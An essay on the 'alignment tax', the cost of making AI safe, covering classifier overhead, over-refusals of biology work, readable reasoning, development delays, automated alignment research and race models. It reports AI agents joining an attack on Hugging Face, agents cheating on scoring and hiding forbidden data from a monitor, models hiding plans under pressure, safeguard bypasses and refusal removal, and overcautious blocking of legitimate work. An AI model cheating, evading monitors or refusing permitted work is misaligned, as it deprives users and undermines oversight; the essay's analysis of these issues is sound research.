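Many developers add a safety classifier, a separate program that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones. It requires extra computing whenever somebody uses the system. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 23.7% increase in computing for a system designed to stop people from tricking a model into helping with weapons. The system also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, but this increase was not statistically significant.

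*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced that overhead. Anthropic first made the system harder to fool by having it read each answer alongside the question. This took about 50% more compute, which implies an overhead of roughly 36%. Anthropic then put a less demanding classifier in front, so that only about a tenth of the traffic reached the more demanding one. With other efficiency improvements, this cut the overhead by a factor of 5.4, to about 7%. Finally, Anthropic screened all traffic with a probe, a very simple classifier that reuses calculations the main model has already made. The final system's overhead was one-fortieth of the 36%, or about 0.9%, which agrees with the roughly 1% reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

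The alignment tax for preventing this kind of misuse is close to zero. The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. Anthropic presents this as the refusal rate on harmless requests, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the share of all traffic flagged, so the rate of mistakes may be lower. More than 1,700 hours of deliberate attacks revealed only one serious weakness.

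The alignment tax was much higher for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 and considered capable enough in biology to give real help to someone developing a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched it with safeguards that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Tech Jack Solutions cites an early Anthropic figure that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But the burden was very uneven, since a biologist would run into the safeguard constantly while a novelist might never notice it.

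An August update cut these diversions in biology by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A drug company paying for the more capable model therefore still got the weaker one for much of its work.

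The safeguards also affected Fable 5's results on independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, the weaker model passed 17.6% of those it received, and the combined rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. If Fable 5 would have passed the diverted tasks at its usual rate, the safeguards lowered the score by 0.8 points.

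Extra refusals don't always make a model much safer. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming work more often. Yet Anthropic had found in its own tests that several less capable models could already do what the method let Fable 5 do. The new classifier therefore interrupted programmers more often while apparently reducing the danger only a little, though it did help settle a dispute with the US government that had taken the model off the market.

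Customers can also pay for refusals directly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model writes anything, including those its biology classifier stops. This includes harmless requests blocked by mistake in the categories where it charges. Anthropic says that charging discourages organised attacks on the safeguards, and that it makes the fewest mistakes in those categories.

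### The price of readable reasoning

A reasoning model's written steps can reveal that it is about to cheat on a task or exceed its instructions, which helps anyone supervising it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that if a developer penalises the model for writing down such plans, it may learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. They recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on the written reasoning, and called the drawbacks of holding back a "monitorability tax". The developer gives up a direct way of improving the model's behaviour, and the unpolished reasoning may be unfit to show to customers.

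OpenAI later reported another way to get readable reasoning. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly. Its longer reasoning is easier to check, but the smaller model uses more computing. If the larger model cost 10 cents per task and the smaller one cost 13 cents for equally good work, the tax would be 30% by Leike's measure.

Spending money on written reasoning may be better than spending the same amount on refusals, because the reasoning can expose misbehaviour that no filter was built to catch. But it helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it, and it doesn't change the model's goals.

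### Staff, computing and time

The best-known estimate of the development tax is an old one from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, in which Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, though he called the estimate "pretty rough". If it is right, most of the money probably went on people and experiments, since the reinforcement learning used less than 2% of GPT-3's training compute.

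He also wrote that the process had taken about nine months for GPT-3, but that by the time of his post OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three, because it could reuse data and software. A company with a six-month lead would lose all of it to a nine-month delay, but only half to a three-month delay.

Later figures cover only parts of the cost. A single round of safety training can take very little computing. Huang and colleagues needed ten minutes on eight chips for DirectRefusal, the method that halved their model's reasoning score. Using more computing can reduce the performance tax. On the smallest Qwen3 model, ThinkSafe took about 3 hours and left the average reasoning score at 44.0%, slightly below the original 45.0%. Two slower methods took 21 and 37 hours and raised it to 45.7%, although one of them left the model less safe. None of these times includes the researchers' work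 or their failed attempts.

Companies publish even less about staff. Anthropic says that in the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams. It gave no headcount, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the development budget this represents. But the alignment tax includes the work those people would otherwise have done.

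Fable 5 also gives a rough idea of the delay a developer may face. Anthropic said that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have held the model back by weeks or months. The improved classifier arrived about two months after the launch. Anthropic avoided most of that delay by accepting more wrongful refusals, so part of its time-to-deployment tax became a performance tax. The training pauses of 2026 were also delays, but the companies imposed them after incidents and hadn't planned them as part of development.

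### The price of a method and the price of alignment

Most of these figures are for refusal training and filters, but intent alignment is about what a system is trying to do. A filter can block a model's answer without changing the model. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon can still cheat or exceed its authority on a permitted task.

Refusals may be easy to add because they require only a small change to the model. Xie and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse harmful requests effectively. Refusals can be just as easy to remove. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes a method that removes them by targeting a single direction in a model's internal calculations, leaving most of its abilities intact. Some studies suggest that refusal training changes behaviour more than the underlying knowledge and reasoning, but *EvalSafetyGap*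 (2026), a survey of this research, cautions that these studies cover only certain models and don't prove that all alignment training is superficial.

About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI's spending on aligning those agents wasn't enough to keep them within their limits, so it can't be the price of agents that do stay within them. Such agents could even cost less, if a better method is found. Anthropic's classifiers became harder to get past while their overhead fell from about 24% to about 1%, and people who expect the alignment tax to be small can fairly cite this.

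But the engineers who built those classifiers had the advantage of knowing which information they wanted to block, and they could count how often the system failed when they paid people to attack it. An agent doing ordinary work might misuse its access in ways nobody has listed, and the individual steps may look harmless.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) may give the most relevant low estimate, because it concerns a model's general tendencies. Its method adds synthetic alignment data to the text from which a model first learns, and the paper reports only a "marginal effect" on general capabilities. The method requires no new algorithm, so developers could adopt it easily. If the resulting tendencies held up in capable agents doing long tasks, that would be strong evidence for a low tax, but a developer can't infer that they will from a small loss of general ability.

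### What a fair measurement would compare

To measure the extra cost of alignment, researchers have to fix both how useful the system must be and how safe. Let C(Z, s) be the lowest cost of building and running a system with usefulness Z and safety s, and let C(Z, 0) be the lowest cost when safety doesn't matter. Then:

tax(s) = [C(Z, s) − C(Z, 0)] / C(Z, 0)

Suppose an unaligned system costs $500 million. A version that refuses dangerous questions costs $510 million, a tax of 2%. A version that also stays within its authorised limits during months of unsupervised work costs $800 million, a tax of 60%. Two researchers could correctly report different taxes for the same company, depending on which version they considered.

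The cost of alignment has to include staff, computing and the income lost through delay. Any measure of usefulness has to include how often the system answers harmless requests, weighted by how often real customers send each kind. If a model refuses a fifth of the mathematics problems it is given and solves the rest, its score on the problems it attempts overstates its usefulness.

An aligned system should be compared with the best unaligned system that a rival could build with the same time and money. Huang and colleagues compare each model with its version from before safety training, while *Who Pays More for Safety?* compares finished models with versions that have had their refusals removed. Both comparisons help isolate the effect of safety training, but neither accounts for what a competitor could have achieved by spending the safety budget on making the model more capable.

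Two methods must also be equally safe before we can compare their alignment taxes. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, ThinkSafe preserved 3 points more reasoning ability than STAR-1, but the STAR-1 version gave far fewer harmful answers, so these results don't show which method has the lower tax. *EvalSafetyGap* likewise recommends measuring safety and usefulness together.

Finally, the test should involve work in which serious misbehaviour could occur. Lee and colleagues tested their models on single requests and left longer conversations and work by agents, among other settings, for later. A better experiment would give aligned and unaligned agents the same long jobs and access to systems they had been told not to touch, then count how many jobs the agents finished and how many limits they broke.

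Such an experiment would be expensive, because serious failures may be rare. If an agent breaks its limits once in 10,000 jobs, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test jobs will include no failures. A developer would need about 30,000 jobs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. At $50 a job, that would cost $1.5 million for each version of the model, which is itself part of the alignment tax. This calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

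## Whether the cost rises or falls as AI becomes more capable

Anthropic can now screen Claude's conversations using about 1% more computing, but the next generation of AI may need different and more expensive methods. If the alignment tax falls as AI improves, developers may only need to give alignment research more time. If it rises, it will be highest when their systems are most dangerous, and probably also most profitable.

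### Yudkowsky's 50%

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compared two projects that have the same ideas about making AI capable and similar amounts of computing. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the careless project takes T years, the careful one needs at least:

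T + min(0.5T, 2)

A two-year project would take three years, and a four-year project would take six. For longer projects, the minimum delay stays at two years, so a ten-year project would take only 20% longer. Yudkowsky was counting serial time, the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, so hiring more people wouldn't remove the delay.

His main evidence comes from engineering that has to be extremely reliable. Space probes need extra checks because nobody can correct them after launch. NASA wrote almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, kept its code smaller than that of larger Linux projects, and he guesses that approving each part added far more than 50% to the development time. In AI, he expects a careful team to build extra parts to monitor the system, wait for people to approve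 its major actions, and stop to rebuild after an alarming result that a careless team would patch. In a note to his Arbital essay, he doubts that any experienced software manager would believe the careful version could take only 1.5 times as long.

NASA's code is a poor comparison for trained models. Programmers write such code line by line, and most of the expense comes from people reviewing it. Training sets a model's parameters, and developers can change its behaviour everywhere at once by training it further, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. But developers avoid the cost of line-by-line review only because a model has no lines to review, so if advanced AI needs the assurance that NASA paid for, somebody will have to invent another way to provide it.

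The space probe is a poor comparison for today's models but a better one for later models. Anthropic could improve Fable 5's biology safeguards after releasing it, whereas no one could fix a probe after launch. A much more capable system might do irreparable harm the first time it failed, so its developers would have to find the faults beforehand, which is a reason to expect the alignment tax to rise.

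OpenBSD's developers were defending against attackers. Quintin Pope replies in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that machine learning, like most fields, differs from computer security, and that people raise children without a security mindset. I think he is right about training, since the training process isn't an adversary. But people do attack models' safeguards, and a model that was already misaligned might do so too.

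The projects in all these comparisons also had to meet a much higher standard than the one in Yudkowsky's claim. NASA wouldn't launch an expensive probe with a 25% chance of working, and a team that accepted those odds could skip many of its checks. A society that wanted a 99% chance of success with AI should expect a longer delay than his minimum. His 50% is a reasonable guess for a new kind of system that has to work the first time, but nobody has measured it.

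### A tax that changes with capability

Yudkowsky gives one figure for one project, while Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024) treats the tax as a curve that can rise and fall as a technology becomes more powerful.

He starts by distinguishing two kinds of safety problem. Engineers can solve some once and then apply the solution cheaply forever, as they did with fire-resistant building materials. Others require ongoing spending, as in computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Most real problems are a mix of the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but using them still makes every transmission slightly less efficient.

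To put both kinds on one graph, Cotton-Barratt measures capability and safety by what people spend on them, in dollars or months of researchers' time. Let C be the total spending on capability so far, and S(C) the total safety spending needed to make a system at that level safe. Then:

safety tax = S(C) / C

If this ratio never exceeds 10%, a developer who always spends 10 cents on safety for each dollar spent on capability will stay safe. In the invented example below, the ratio rises to a peak and then falls. The last column gives the ratio for the spending added since the previous row.

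| Capability spending so far ($bn) | Safety spending needed so far ($bn) | Safety tax | Tax on the latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 15% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 6% | 5% |

Spending enough on safety in total doesn't help if the money comes after the danger. A developer who paid a steady 10% would have spent $1 trillion on safety by the last row, when only $600 billion was necessary, but would have been $30 billion short at the peak and $50 billion short in the row after it.

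Cotton-Barratt lists four features of the curve that make it hard to coordinate on paying, and guesses at their order of importance. The height of the peak comes first. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to pay, while one that reaches 1,000 times the spending on capability would require very serious coordination. The suddenness of the peak comes second. If a breakthrough takes a developer straight from the second row of the table to the third, it has spent $0.5 billion on safety and now needs $40 billion, so almost all its new work must go into safety until it catches up. The peak's duration is third, because people may accept a brief sacrifice more readily than a long one. The final level of the tax is fourth, because competition will have had plenty of time to wear down the willingness to pay it.

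He expects a peak because safety costs include research as well as routine precautions. A powerless technology needs little of either, and a fully mature one needs only the precautions because nothing important is left to discover. In between, developers have to pay for both. The curve could also have several peaks, or none above the final level if researchers finished the safety work before they finished making the technology efficient.

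No system is perfectly safe, so Cotton-Barratt also draws a separate curve, or contour, for each level of risk people might tolerate. Suppose the 40% tax at the peak leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe. Cutting that risk to 1% might take a 50% tax if the contours are close together, or a 400% tax if they are far apart. He expects them to be close together when engineers understand a problem well and safety is mostly a matter of backups, and far apart when engineers have little idea how hard the problem is, as may be true of AI.

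According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends strongly on how hard people try to reduce it. He thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower it to 7%. On that view, accepting a high alignment tax would greatly reduce the risk, though 7% is still enormous.

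In the model, money can buy safety at any time. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that some safety work may have to wait until AI reaches a certain level, and that some may take time to think through. Either would cause Yudkowsky's serial delay, which a developer can't remove by spending more at the peak.

### Where the peak might come

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. This fits his general argument for a peak in the middle, because such systems could defeat many human precautions while much of the safety research remained unfinished. He also thinks AI is unusual in that particular advances may change how large the tax is. For example, an AI system that could do safety research reliably would reduce the effort needed for all the later work.

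The peak could come earlier if current alignment methods depend on people being able to judge what AI systems do. Raters who can rank two summaries of a news article may not be able to rank two designs for a new computer chip. Leike warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that making OpenAI's alignment training faster wouldn't help with later models, because the techniques would stop working at some point.

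In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) was much more optimistic but still thought the hardest part lay ahead. By then he was working at Anthropic, where the best overall measure of alignment came from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure between May and November 2025. Some new training examples and prompts, along with synthetic data for the reward model, almost eliminated one serious kind of misbehaviour by agents. Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins by its models, which showed that the audits didn't cover everything an agent might do.

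Leike says alignment is currently "on easy mode" because people can still understand what models produce, which lets them write training data, check transcripts and tell whether a change has worked. Once models act in ways nobody understands, he expects alignment to feel like trying to improve a score on a test that researchers can't see and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 working on tasks whose answers are hard to judge, but made little progress.

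Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, reaches a similar conclusion in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but says researchers have so far faced only the easy versions of the hard problems. When a person can check what a model did, researchers have a correct answer to work from and can keep making changes until the fault disappears, but they have no such answer for a system smarter than its overseers.

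Hubinger worries most about training AI to pursue goals over long periods, such as running a business for profit. That training rewards a system for gathering money and influence and for avoiding being shut down. A system with its own long-term goals would also have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed them. Rewarding good results would then no longer correct its goals, since it would already be producing good results. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this problem would be catastrophic at 20–25%. He thought developers had barely begun this kind of training by late 2025, so the good behaviour of current models was weak evidence about the risk.

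Optimists can answer that current models do count as evidence. They became far more capable without becoming the single-minded goal-pursuers that many early writers had expected. Hubinger himself has lowered his estimate of the chance that learning to predict text would by itself produce a misaligned model, from 5–10% to 1–5%. That supports optimism about the training developers have already done at scale, but he is worried about training they have yet to do.

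Alignment costs more when human reviewers get worse at judging a model's answers. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of bad answers today but only 60% once the tasks become harder. If reviewers make independent mistakes, four of them together will miss 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, so the developer can restore the old standard for four times the price of review. If they all miss the same 40%, adding reviewers doesn't help and the developer needs a new method. The tax would then jump, and it might do so on the hardest tasks well before AI was superintelligent in general.

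According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their written specifications, but the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, safety is rising, but the amount of safety required is rising faster.

### Whether AI can do the alignment research

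The strongest reason to expect the tax to fall again is that AI might do much of the alignment research. OpenAI already had this plan when it set up the Superalignment team. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the aim as building a trustworthy AI researcher of about human level and using it to solve the rest of the problem within four years. Leike still argues for a version of this plan. He says people themselves only need to align a system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, not a superintelligence. They should be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field.

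AI already saves researchers some labour. Leike reports that in an informal poll around November 2025, managers on Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they expected the smaller teams with AI tools to get as much done as the full teams without them, their answers imply that the tools raised each person's output by about 11–33%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether AI could help alignment research keep pace with capability. In the study behind it, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether agents built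 on Claude Opus 4.8 could mitigate ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a shared survey of earlier research. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see and build on one another's results, but they weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data.

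The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model started at 60% and rose to 94%, the method closed 85% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests for each fault using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

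The agents found improvements for all ten faults. The leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained models did better than the originals on almost every fault.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted ideas for seven faults, and on all seven the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%. Starting from a human idea made no difference to the agents' performance.

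The comparison favoured the agents, which could try something, see the score and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and didn't learn how it scored in time to improve it. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining what the agents find.

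An agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's work. The agents' figure excludes the cost of the AI monitors and the chips used for training. For faults that researchers can already measure, AI could greatly reduce the development tax.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands or more. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the researchers judged the result by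 the same score Sonnet was trying to improve. That score covered only the ten faults, so the experiment doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

Chen and colleagues also found that 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, involved cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. In some, it tried to disguise forbidden training data from the monitor. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

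The study's title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, makes a broader claim because it omits the qualifier "well-characterized". The qualifier is fairer, since an agent can't improve a score for a fault nobody knows how to measure. Some faults may also appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. If each of the 150 attempts needed a three-day experiment and only five could run at once, the search would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to test. In that case, the alignment tax would rise even with AI doing the research.

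### Research that looks right

A more serious objection is that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system was safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research weren't trying to deceive anyone.

Somebody eventually has to combine the research into an estimate of whether the next system is safe to use. That takes judgements with no clear standard of success, such as how much an honesty test reveals about behaviour outside the test. If human judgement is systematically wrong on these questions, training AI on human approval will teach it to make the mistakes that people don't notice. AIs doing research may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py", which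 would reveal the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

Combining the results is risky even when each is correct. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they share a flaw, perhaps because copies of one AI model designed them all, the chance could be as high as 10%. Human researchers share biases too, but researchers from different laboratories probably have more varied blind spots than copies of the same model. In other sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, but in alignment they might not be exposed until the system is released.

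Leike replies that researchers can turn many of the unclear tasks into measurable ones, and that judgements of taste take up only a small fraction of their time. They could also let AI try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments. That should make research faster, but if the repeated experiments share a flaw, they will all produce the same wrong result. The small fraction of time spent on judgements of taste may also include the most important decision, whether to trust the system.

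In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith suggests using AI on the measurable experiments first, including experiments on better ways to evaluate AI's work. I find this the most promising approach because people could test an evaluation method on problems whose answers they already know, though they would still have to predict whether it would work on problems whose answers they don't know.

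### How a 1,000% tax can come to 11%

Leike's point that alignment research can bear a very high performance tax comes down to a simple formula. Let a be the cost of the research before any tax, as a share of the budget for the next AI model, and let t be the tax. The research then costs:

a × (1 + t)

In Leike's example, a = 1% and t = 1,000%, which gives 0.01 × (1 + 10) = 11% of the budget. The developer could run the research system eleven times for every useful result and still spend about a ninth of what the new model costs.

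His condition was that the tax must not rise much from one generation to the next. If it triples each time while the amount of work stays the same, the cost rises from 11% of the budget to 31% and then 91%. The cost also depends heavily on a, the research's share of the budget before tax. If a were 5%, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to 55%.

Leike also considers the case where one discovery would solve alignment for all later systems. The tax then matters only if it makes the discovery too expensive. If the work would cost $1 billion untaxed and humanity could raise $50 billion in time, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to $11 billion, which humanity could still afford. He suggests that even a 100-fold tax might be acceptable in some cases, but in this example it would push the cost above $50 billion.

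The formula assumes that extra spending can make up for what the system lacks. That is reasonable if the system writes ten bad programs for each good one, because researchers can run them all and keep the one that works. But if it produces eleven safety arguments and nobody can tell which is sound, paying for all eleven doesn't help. The 11% figure therefore depends on the human judgement that Hubinger and Bowkis expect to weaken.

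### When to research and when to prepare to pay

If Yudkowsky is right, alignment work has to start when the project does, because the steps that cause the delay can't be done in the last few months. Before anyone knew exactly what the extra time was for, developers and governments would also need to agree to a delay of a year or two.

Cotton-Barratt's curve suggests that companies should sacrifice most around the peak. A permanent rule that they spend 10% on safety would be unnecessarily strict at the start of the example above and dangerously lax in the middle. A better agreement would raise the requirement as systems reached set levels of capability, and people would have to negotiate it while the tax was still low. If a problem needed continued spending, they would also need an inspector or regulator that kept working after the peak.

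Nick Bostrom has also argued for waiting near the end of development, this time considering only the interests of people alive today. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports that his model usually favours moving quickly towards advanced AI, then slowing down for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Longer delays are worthwhile only when safety research advances at a moderate speed, because very fast research soon lowers the risk anyway and people gain little by waiting for very slow research.

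Hubinger supports automating alignment research but doesn't want people to put off the hard problems until AI can work on them. The AIs doing the research must themselves be aligned, which may require solving some of those problems first. People who haven't worked on the problems won't know what to ask for or how to judge the answer, and a race may leave no time to do everything at the end. He would start now on methods for reading a model's internal workings. A more capable model can get better at behaving well in a test, but he sees no fundamental reason why it should also get better at hiding its internal reasoning. If he is right, these methods could prevent a sharp rise in the tax when people can no longer judge behaviour directly. He would also build models with known faults, so that researchers could practise finding problems before they met them in a system they couldn't check.

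Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends making alignment one of the first fields that AI automates, and collecting the data this requires now. One group can do this alone, whereas delaying dangerous AI may take wide agreement. Funders also have a reason to save some of their money, since it may buy far more work in a few years if research costs $4 an hour. But they would need to spend enough before then to create tests for faults that nobody can yet measure, or the cheap AI researchers will have nothing useful to work on.

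## Whether one developer can pay while its rivals do not

A developer that pays the alignment tax when it is highest may lose customers, income and its lead to rivals that don't. Being ahead gives it some time, but how much that helps also depends on how the rivals respond. They may relax because the pressure on them has eased, or take more risks because they see a chance to overtake. Several researchers have modeled this contest mathematically. Their models are useful for finding out which assumptions lead to each response, though they can't forecast what a real company will do.

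### A contest between safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, imagine developers who buy computing and split it between safety and performance. Performance wins the contest, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts every developer, including the careful ones. A developer's performance p and safety s depend on its spending:

p = B Xₚ^β

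s = A Xₛ^α p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing a developer uses for performance and safety, and B and A measure how efficiently it turns computing into each. The exponents β and α set how fast performance and safety grow with computing. At 0.5, for example, four times the computing gives twice the result. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of computing produces. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax.

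The number s stands for odds. An s of 10 means odds of 10 to 1 that the developer won't cause a disaster, which is a probability of s/(1 + s), or about 91%. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins the contest. With two developers, the chance of avoiding one is:

σ = [s₁/(1 + s₁)] × [s₂/(1 + s₂)]

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so the first developer's is q₁ = p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Its expected payoff is:

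u₁ = σq₁ − (1 − σ)d₁ − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

The prize is worth 1, d₁ is this developer's loss from a disaster, and r is the price of a unit of computing. Each developer chooses the spending that maximises its own payoff, given what the other does. Its spending on safety also protects its rival, while its spending on performance takes the prize from its rival. Each therefore has a reason to spend less on safety than would be best for both.

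### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

If the developers are identical, a higher price of computing makes disaster less likely when θ is greater than α/β and more likely when θ is smaller, because multiplying both kinds of spending by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). When that exponent is positive, safety grows as the industry grows. When it is negative, safety falls, because higher performance reduces it by more than the extra safety spending raises it.

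Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1, and let A = 10 and B = 1. Two developers each spend one unit on safety and one on performance. Then p = 1 and s = 10 whatever θ is, and the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster is 17.4%. Now computing becomes cheap and each spends 16 units on safety and 16 on performance, so p rises to 4:

- With θ = 0.5, s = 10 × 4 × 4^(−0.5) = 20, and the chance of disaster falls to 9.3%.
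- With θ = 1.5, s = 10 × 4 × 4^(−1.5) = 5, and the chance of disaster rises to 30.6%.

Real developers wouldn't keep the split equal. If a disaster costs each of them as much as the prize is worth (d = 1), and both choose their best spending, cutting the price of computing by three quarters has these effects:

| θ | Chance of disaster at a price of 0.1 | Chance of disaster at a price of 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
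| 0.5 | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| 1.5 | 13.5% | 15.0% |

The changes go in the same direction but are much smaller because the developers adjust. The risk at the higher price starts lower with θ = 1.5 because developers have less reason to buy performance that makes safety so expensive.

Whether a government should want cheap computing therefore also depends on whether the alignment tax rises with capability. Jensen and colleagues point to language models whose helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, which suggests a low θ. They admit that researchers know far less about how safety grows with computing than about how performance does.

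### Whom to help

A government or a cloud company could also offer cheap computing to only one developer. If the discount is large enough, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can stop racing and spend on safety. A small discount can lower that chance, because the rivals are still close enough to catch up, and the quickest way to do so is to move computing from safety to performance.

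When one developer is better at producing performance and the trade-off between performance and safety is fairly strong, a modest discount does the most good if it goes to that leader, because it relieves the pressure on it. Giving the discount to the laggard narrows the gap and leads both to cut corners on safety. When the trade-off is very strong, giving no discount is safest. When it is weak and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better, because helping the leader would widen its lead and tempt the laggard to skimp on safety.

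One surprising result is that a discount can make a disaster more likely if it goes to the developer that cares more about safety. Suppose the discount raises that developer's chance of avoiding a disaster from 95% to 96%, but its rival cuts safety to compete, lowering its own chance from 90% to 86%. The chance that both avoid a disaster falls from 85.5% to 82.6%. If the rival had received the discount instead, it would have felt less pressure, and the careful developer would have sacrificed little safety to keep up.

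*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, one of a series of posts about the model, defines the careful developer as the one with more to lose from a disaster. In the post's simplest examples, if one developer must pay more for computing, it should be the careful one, because it will cut safety less in response. This remains true when the careful developer is also better at producing safety. But if the careful developer is better at producing performance, it should get the lower price over a middle range of θ, because the lower price then strengthens a leader.

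A developer can also be careful in the sense that it believes safety is expensive, which corresponds to a low estimate of A. Jensen and colleagues give one developer the correct value, 10, and progressively raise the other's estimate above it. If only the winner of the contest can cause a disaster, helping the first developer is always better once the second is confident enough that safety is easy. When their estimates are closer together, helping the overconfident developer may be safer.

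The harm from helping a careful developer depends heavily on who can cause a disaster. If the loser of the race can cause one, a desperate rival stays dangerous even as its chance of winning shrinks. The model doesn't let anyone leave the race, so a rival facing a stronger opponent always buys some performance, whereas a real company might give up, merge or make a product that doesn't compete. The model also assumes that developers all want the same prize, and value safety only because they would lose that prize and more in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer who cared only about safety would behave differently.

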